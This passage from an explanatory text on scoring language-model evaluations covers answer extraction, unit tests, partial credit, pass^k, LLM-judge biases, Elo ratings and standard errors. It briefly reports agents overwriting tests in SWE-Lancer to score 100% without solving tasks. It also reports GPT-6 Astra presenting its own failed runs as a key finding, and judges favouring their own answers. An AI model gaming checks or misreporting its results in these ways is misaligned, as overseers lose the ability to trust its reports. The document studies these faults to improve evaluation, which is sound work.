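Multiple-choice options also contain clues to the right answer, and these remain when the model writes its choice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was correct on 41% of MMLU-Pro, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten options. This shows that the clues exist, though a model being tested may not use them.

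Chandak and colleagues then compared ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, a benchmark whose answers a program can verify. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the program's grading of free-form answers. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the model does | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Sees all the options and picks one | 0.26 |
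| Judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Sees no options, and software compares their log-probabilities | 0.07 |
| Writes a free answer, and a small language model compares it with the reference | 0.97 |

When picking from the options gave the wrong verdict, the error favoured the model 85% of the time. The figure for log-probabilities was very low, possibly because the model had no chance to work through the problem.

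When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%, so blind guessing explains only part of the drop. The ranking of some models also changed, with several GPT models moving up. But free answers can't simply replace multiple choice, because many questions need the options to make clear what kind of answer is wanted. Filtering out such questions removed more than half of the data.

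### Extracting the answer

Software has to find the answer in the model's reply before scoring it. One common rule is to take the last number. Suppose the correct answer is $35. If the model writes "The refund is $35 and will arrive within 5 days", the software extracts 5 and marks a correct answer wrong. If the model writes "The refund is $95, made up of $60 for the kettle and $35 for the lamp", the software extracts 35 and marks a wrong answer correct.

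Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how the extraction rule affects scores by saving one set of replies from Qwen3-8B to all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and scoring them with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and searching for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. The replies were identical, so the 36-point range came entirely from extraction. Only reading a sample of the replies can show which rule is most accurate.

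A fixed rule can't extract an answer from a reply that was cut off before the model gave one. When Verma limited replies to 256 tokens, 59.2% of them hit the limit and the score was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost every reply finished and the score was 93.18%.

Berriche and colleagues found a similar fault in RedSage-Bench, whose software stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning before its answer, so the software cut it off and recorded empty replies. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 points. Such extreme cases are rare. Across the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points and the largest was 79.7.

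Berriche and colleagues recommend reporting how many replies the scoring rule extracted no answer from, which can reveal the worst failures. Cases where the rule extracts the wrong number from a reply are harder to notice.

Strict rules are sometimes fair. If the shop's payment software needs digits and the prompt says so, "thirty-five dollars" is a real mistake. But Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test formatting, so points lost for punctuation in those tests were unrelated to cybersecurity.

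### Unit tests and final states

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can reject good code, as with the hidden requirements in SWE-bench Verified, and they can accept bad code when no test covers the case it gets wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect patches. Leading agents' scores were so close that, according to the paper, weak tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

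*Fuzz testing* covers more cases by generating random inputs and comparing the code's output with that of a reference program, but the inputs must be varied enough. For example, if a function should leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, a program that always returns zero will pass when every random input is negative. Zhu and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in KernelBench, in which models write fast code for graphics processors. The fuzzer varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so code that would fail on other shapes could pass.

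For agents that act on a database or a website, the scorer can compare the final state with the correct one. It needs to accept every valid outcome and check that the parts that should have stayed the same did so. For example, if the task is to refund a lamp, a scorer that checks only the lamp's refund would pass an agent that also refunded a kettle.

An agent can pass a state check by doing nothing when the correct outcome is no change. In the original τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final database was unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. It would have failed these tasks if they had also required the agent to tell the customer why the change was impossible.

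The recorded state may also misrepresent what happened. In CVE-Bench, agents attack deliberately vulnerable web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without running. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

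### How far faulty scorers misstate performance

Zhu and colleagues based the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* on problems like these and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. They distinguish two requirements. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means the scorer passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

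| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks, and copying out the whole database passes a few others | A score of up to 40% without any skill |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | The random inputs are too similar | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, and the scorer no longer found what it was looking for | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
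| WebArena | The text matching ignores extra wrong answers, and an LLM judge accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

Zhu and colleagues put the errors at up to 100% in relative terms, but the figures in the table measure different things. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores an agent could get by doing nothing or cheating. Published scores weren't necessarily wrong by that much, since a capable agent that correctly refuses an impossible request deserves its pass. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of actual errors, because they come from rechecking code that had passed and from running a real agent.

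Zhu and colleagues picked popular benchmarks, so seven out of ten also can't be taken as the rate for agent benchmarks in general. Developers have since corrected some of the benchmarks they picked, including τ-bench.

Two simple checks would have exposed several of these faults. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a solver known to be correct and confirming that it passes every task. An evaluator can also run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it fails.

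### Partial credit

Most agent benchmarks give one point for a completed task and nothing otherwise. This *all-or-nothing* scoring matches what a customer wants, but it gives zero both to an agent that fails at the last step and to one that never starts. *Partial credit* awards a share of the point for each requirement met. A *progress measure* records how far the agent got, for example by counting the milestones it reached.

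The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring affects how large the same improvement looks. Suppose a task has ten steps that succeed independently, and a new model raises the success rate per step from 80% to 90%. If each step earns a tenth of a point, the average score also rises from 80% to 90%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it rises from about 11% (0.8¹⁰) to 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Progress measures are most useful when nearly every attempt fails. In the laboratory trial with biology novices, for example, the completion rate alone would not have shown that language models helped people.

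Partial credit can also reward results that are worthless or harmful. If the refund task has four equally weighted requirements, an agent that meets all of them except the identity check scores 75%, even though it may have refunded $35 to the wrong person. One solution is to make some requirements compulsory and give partial credit only for the others. Evaluation designers still have to choose the weights, and a model can still earn points for easy steps without finishing the task.

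Scoring conventions can change which model ranks higher. Berriche and colleagues compared model rankings on two pairs of similar tasks from different benchmarks. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The rankings differed mainly because some tasks gave partial credit and others didn't, and because the tasks treated alternative names for the same thing differently.

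Multiple-choice exams can also give partial credit. An exam could give one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and minus a third of a point for a wrong answer. A student who guesses blindly among four options then gains nothing on average, since 1/4 − (3/4)(1/3) = 0. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models with six schemes from education, including ones that reward leaving a question blank, eliminating wrong options or correcting a first answer. These schemes changed the rankings more than rewording the prompts for ordinary scoring did, and they better predicted which models users prefer. This may be partly because they reward different abilities. GPT-5 rarely left a question blank and readily corrected itself, while weaker models often left blanks.

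### Combining repeated attempts

Evaluators can estimate pass@k and pass^k from more than k attempts at an item. If an agent makes n independent attempts and c of them succeed, evaluators can estimate what would happen with only k attempts by treating them as a random selection from the n. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, all equally likely.

The draw contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The chance of at least one success is therefore

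pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The draw contains nothing but successes if all k come from the c successes, so

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts failed, there are zero ways to choose k failed attempts, so pass@k is exactly 1. With three failures, for example, pass@4 is 1.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw three of the attempts. Only one draw contains all three failures, so pass@3 = 1 − 1/120 = 0.992. In C(7, 3) = 35 draws, all three attempts are successes, so pass^3 = 35/120 = 0.292.

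A simpler method is to put the observed rate of 0.7 into the formulas for independent attempts, which gives 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 for pass@3 and 0.7³ = 0.343 for pass^3. On average, this underestimates pass@3 and overestimates pass^3. The counting formulas don't have this bias, because every draw of three is a fair sample of three attempts.

The 0.992 is useful to a programmer only if they can reliably tell which of three drafts works. Otherwise they have to pick one blindly, and they succeed 70% of the time. For the shop, 0.292 is how often three customers with the same request would all get the right result. The chance for one customer in one conversation is again 0.7.

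Evaluators have to calculate these figures for each item before averaging over the items. Suppose an agent succeeds in all ten attempts at one item and none of its ten attempts at another. Both pass@3 and pass^3 are 1 for the first item and 0 for the second, so both average 0.5. If the evaluator instead pools the attempts into 10 successes out of 20, pass@3 becomes 0.895 and pass^3 becomes 0.105, because pooling treats the agent as if it had a 50% success rate on each item. Evaluators therefore can't calculate either measure from the overall success rate alone. An agent that always passes three-quarters of the items and always fails the rest has a pass^3 of 75%, while an agent with a 75% success rate on every item has a pass^3 of 42%.

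### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

Google DeepMind applied pass^k to simple questions in a benchmark released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 544 questions, some with images, which most people can answer without special knowledge. One question includes an image of a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 *families* of four closely related versions each.

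To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four versions correctly four times out of four, which makes 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model answered every question six times. By the formula above, one wrong answer out of six lowers a question's pass^4 from 1 to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

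Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had been equally likely on every question, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

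The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from a seed question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this selection could have slightly favoured OpenAI's models, which took the top two places on single attempts.

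The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. A fair comparison on family pass^4 would require the same people to answer all four versions repeatedly, and they would probably remember their earlier answers.

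## Scoring by human and model judges

A program can check that the shop's agent refunded $35, but not whether it explained the refund clearly or treated an annoyed customer kindly. Fixed rules work when the evaluator can describe every acceptable result in advance. They are not enough when good responses differ widely, as apologies and research plans do, or when a response can meet every checkable requirement and still be bad.

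Researchers at Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to communicate its point, although the model had many examples of Epoch AI's style. A program could compare the plotted numbers with the data, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the chart was too cluttered.

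### Grades, rubrics and choices

A judge can give a response a single grade, check it against a *rubric* (a list of requirements, often with points for each), or choose the better of two responses.

| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge returns | What the average means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade | One reply to the customer | 7 out of 10 | Quality on that judge's own scale |
| Rubric | One reply and a list, such as "states the amount" and "says when the money arrives" | A mark for each requirement | The share of requirements met |
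| Choice | Two replies to the same customer | The better one | How often a model beats a particular opponent |

Single grades are quick to collect, but two people may give the same work a 7 and a 5. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but like any partial credit, it can give a high score to unusable work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch AI's rubric items on average, yet Hong and colleagues say that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

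Judges can choose between two replies without a rating scale, but both replies may be bad. Grading answers as correct or incorrect estimates a model's accuracy, while choosing between two answers estimates how often judges prefer the model to its opponent (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

### When people disagree

Evaluators usually check other scorers against human ratings, so it matters how well people agree with one another. The raw share of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two employees each approve 90 of 100 replies, and their verdicts match on 84. If each had handed out 90 approvals at random, they would still have matched on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

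κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement about open-ended chat can be nearly this low. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) re-rated by hand 200 French and English items from sites where the public votes on models' answers, and got a kappa of 0.2. They attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task, noise and subjectivity.

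Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake. A rater who overlooked that the agent also refunded the kettle would change the rating on being told. Other disagreements remain even when raters have all the facts. Suppose a customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline because her mother was in hospital. One rater prefers a reply that bends the rule and another prefers one that treats every customer alike, because they weigh kindness and equal treatment differently. Experts also apply different standards. The maintainers in METR's audit rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which their projects had once accepted.

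An evaluator can roughly separate error from differences of value by having the same people rate some items twice. Someone who contradicts their own earlier rating was probably careless or undecided, while two people who disagree but each repeat their own rating probably have different standards. In that case, taking a majority vote imposes one group's standard rather than removing noise. If 60% of raters prefer the strict reply to the hospital request, the majority label marks that reply as correct, and a model that gives the reply the other 40% prefer gets no credit. Reporting the split and describing the raters would preserve the information lost in the majority label.

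### How an LLM judge works

Human ratings are slow and expensive, which is why many evaluators use an LLM judge. JudgeArena is open-source software that runs several well-known benchmarks of this kind with a judge of the evaluator's choice. Its default procedure is as follows:

1. The software collects two models' replies to the same prompt.
2. It sends the judge the prompt, both replies and a short instruction meant to reduce known biases.
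3. The judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 10. The evaluator can also have it explain its reasons first.
4. The software turns the scores s_A and s_B into a probability that B is better, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))). Scores of 6 and 8 give 0.65, and scores of 1 and 10 give 0.94.
5. If the evaluator wants a check on order, the software swaps the replies and asks again.

In AlpacaEval, the judge names the better reply with a single token, and the software reads the probabilities of the two options. In Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and then picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one reply to a clear win for the other.

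Lushtaku and colleagues compared ten such judges with human votes on English prompts and found agreement (kappa) between 0.08 and 0.17. They write that the judges did better than the researchers' own manual ratings, but they report a kappa of 0.2 for those ratings, which is higher than the best judges' 0.17. The two figures also come from different samples, so we can't tell from them whether people or models agree better with the voters. In a wider test, agreement in three languages was too low to rule out chance, and JudgeArena excludes those languages by default.

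A judge that often disagrees with people about individual pairs of replies can still rank models usefully, because errors in opposite directions cancel over many pairs. The judges' rankings of 20 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.48 to 0.78, though with so few models the margins of error are wide. Errors that consistently favour one kind of reply don't cancel, however many pairs the judge compares.

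### Order and length

A judge may choose a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The direction of position bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one case. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second summary. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of them. An evaluator therefore can't use a single measurement of a judge's bias to correct its scores in every evaluation.

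Stronger judges tend to show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, while GPT-5.4 missed the paper's target of under five points. A judge with a difference near zero may still be inconsistent, because it could favour the first reply on half the pairs and the second on the other half.

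The usual remedy is to show the judge both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This removes unreliable verdicts, but those that remain are still often wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 47–51% of the pairs where order changed their choice, and on 60–69% of the others.

The order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect which response ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging the criteria changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

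Judges also tend to reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all the answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Longer answers may deserve part of this advantage, since they can cover more, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. The effect was much weaker in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where the longer response won 53.7% of comparisons. An evaluator can test whether a judge rewards padding by lengthening some replies without adding content and having the judge score them again.

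### Do judges favour their own output?

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of its competitors'. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because the other judges also tended to put those answers first. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They measured bias as the average rank an answer got from the seven other judges minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them at about 1.7, a bias of 2.94 places.

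All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The smallest bias was 0.32, for Qwen3.8-27B. The biases aren't fully comparable, because an answer that already ranks near the top has little room to rise. Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was below average but close to the most it could have shown, about 1.0, because the other judges already put its answers at about 2.0.

The judges didn't know who had written the answers, and telling them slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent the bias. Removing the rubric barely changed it. The models may be responding to familiar style, or they may apply the same medical judgments when they score answers as when they write them. For example, a model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe would recommend it and then score that recommendation highly.

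*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference is uncertainty of this sort, because judges make mistakes on questions they find hard, whoever wrote the answers. It compared each judge's preference for its own answers with a baseline from models of similar ability. Accounting for this baseline removed nearly all of the measured self-preference, on average, on a set of maths problems. On MMLU, however, seven of the eleven models still favoured their own answers to a statistically significant degree. Ansari and colleagues hold answer quality constant but have no such baseline for the judge's ability, so some of their 1.22 places could come from shared mistakes rather than a preference for the model's own writing. The distinction matters less to someone reading a leaderboard, because the judge's own model gains in either case.

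A similar problem can affect comparisons with people. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which found that LLM judges may favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written it. If the shop used an LLM judge to compare its agent's replies with its employees' replies, the agent could score higher even if its replies were no better.

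Using a stronger judge may not reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more capable models don't show less of it and can show more. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. The safest panel would leave out the families of the models being compared.

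### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall score with simple algebra. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, p the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ the rate at which it accepts correct answers, and q₀ the rate at which it rejects wrong ones.

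The accepted answers come from two groups. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up θq₁ of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). So

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, which means that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

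If the judge accepts 60% of the answers, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. As a check, if 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 450 of those and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

With the same judge, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it. As a result, the 40-point gap between models with true accuracies of 50% and 90% shrinks to 24 points.

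Estimating q₁ and q₀ requires people to label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored. This *calibration set* needs enough correct answers and enough wrong ones, because q₁ is estimated only from the correct answers and q₀ only from the wrong ones. The formula then moves the judge's score towards the score those people would have given. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and assume that any disagreement between raters has been settled, so the correction can't resolve disagreements over values.

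Using human labels to correct a judge's scores can give a less precise estimate than using the same number of labels without the judge. If people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the corrected estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other answers. Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. For a model that is right half the time, and with q₀ and q₁ equal, the judge improves precision only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, was accurate enough to improve precision, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

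### Sharing one calibration between models

An evaluator can measure q₀ and q₁ once and reuse them for every new model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates whichever model wrote the answer. A judge looks more worthwhile when such reuse is possible.

Suppose two support agents, A and B, are each right half the time, but B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either agent, but it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, so their raw scores are 60% and 65%. If the evaluator applies A's calibration to both, the corrected scores are 50% and 58%. The correction widens the false gap from five points to eight because it divides the difference between the scores by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. A less accurate judge would make this divisor smaller and the error larger.

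Fiedler found a severe case on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared calibration widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to contain the true value in 95% of such studies) of 19 to 49 points. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

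Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from a model's accuracy in its own human-labelled sample and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it. As the judge gets worse, the adjustment gets less weight. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

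Fiedler recommends estimating q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model before using one calibration for all of them, and reporting the results. A clear difference between models is a reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can still mislead when no difference is found. On the maths questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, and the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

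### Public votes and the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects preferences from the public. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because visitors write their own prompts, the site covers requests that test writers might not think of. The results depend on who visits, what they ask and whether they notice mistakes in a fluent answer.

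The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such votes into ratings. It gives each AI model a single strength R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1250 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)) of votes, or 57%. A model with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect these predictions, so the software fixes one model's rating and chooses the others to make people's votes as probable as possible.

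This makes it possible to compare models that have not been matched directly. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, A should beat C six times as often as it loses, or 86% of the time. The prediction can fail if the models have different strengths. For example, if A beats B mainly on coding and B beats C mainly on poetry, the result of A against C depends on which prompts visitors send.

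JudgeArena uses the same calculation with an LLM judge in place of the voters. On 2,000 comparisons between 20 models, its ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average, which Lushtaku and colleagues call a faithful approximation. It is accurate enough to separate Qwen3.5-9B from Olmo-3-7B-Think, which they estimated to be 217 points apart. But a 54-point error makes two equal models look as if one beats the other 58% of the time, so the method can't reliably order models whose ratings are close.

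### A few votes and many variants

A few votes can also decide which model ranks first in human ratings. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Chatbot Arena data for the votes that most influenced the ranking. They found that removing just two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which isn't visible from their ranks alone.

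A developer can also gain from testing many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. They argue that developers who can do this and disclose only the best result gain an unfair advantage. LMArena replied that developers decide how many variants to submit, so a difference in numbers isn't unequal treatment. It also said that it publishes ratings only for released models.

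That policy stops a developer from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. Luck will tend to have raised that variant's rating, as with any repeated selection on a public test. Counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen would remove this error from the published rating, but the developer would still benefit from having picked, from 27 candidates, the one whose style visitors like best.

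## Uncertainty in a reported score

If the shop's agent passes 38 of 50 items, its score is exactly 76%. The uncertainty is in what the shop concludes from that score, which may be about how well the agent handles these 50 requests or how well it would handle all the requests that customers send.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, calls these two quantities *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. The observed 76% is a reasonable estimate of both, but the margins of error differ. If the agent is run again on the same fifty items, the score changes only because the agent answers differently. With fifty new items, the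 score could also change because the items are easier or harder.

The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can decide whether one model counts as better than another. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

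Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate when the items themselves matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) adds the case of comparing two models on the same published problems. But most people who quote a coding score are making a claim about coding in general, which concerns generalized accuracy. The usual formulas for generalized accuracy treat the items as a random sample, which few benchmarks are, so the margin of error does not account for how accuracy might differ on other kinds of work.

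### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model has probability p of passing an item picked at random. Its score on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent scores add, so the number of passes on n items has a variance of np(1 − p). The accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

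SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 42% to 58%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. This fails on short tests with extreme results. An agent that passes 20 items out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, even though a perfect score on 20 items doesn't show that it never fails.

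The formula is meant for generalized accuracy and usually overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. A model that always passes the same 82 HumanEval tasks and always fails the other 82 scores exactly 50% on every run, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 4 points, because a different set of 164 tasks might have included more that it fails.

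### Items that share a source

Adding up the variances is correct only if the items are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. If each passage has m questions and the results within a passage have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor is 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, in which case the ten questions carry no more information than one.

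Evaluators can allow for this without estimating ρ by calculating a *clustered standard error*. They subtract the overall mean from each score, add up the differences within each passage, square each total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. Miller (2024) did this for Anthropic's models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages. It barely changed the standard error on RACE-H, another reading test.

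Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect the spread of scores by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic. This dataset contains many variants of each school maths problem, all generated from one template. A small maths model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each had ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

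The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. By this formula, a score on the 100 problems is about as precise as a score on 13 independent ones.

Items from the same software project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variance in results for a typical agent. Forty tasks, twenty from each of two projects, still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random, because the effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of tasks per project.

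### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 items once.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| A wrong | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Model A scores 82% and model B scores 80%. By the formula above, their standard errors are 1.72 and 1.79 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.72² + 1.79²), or about 2.5 points.

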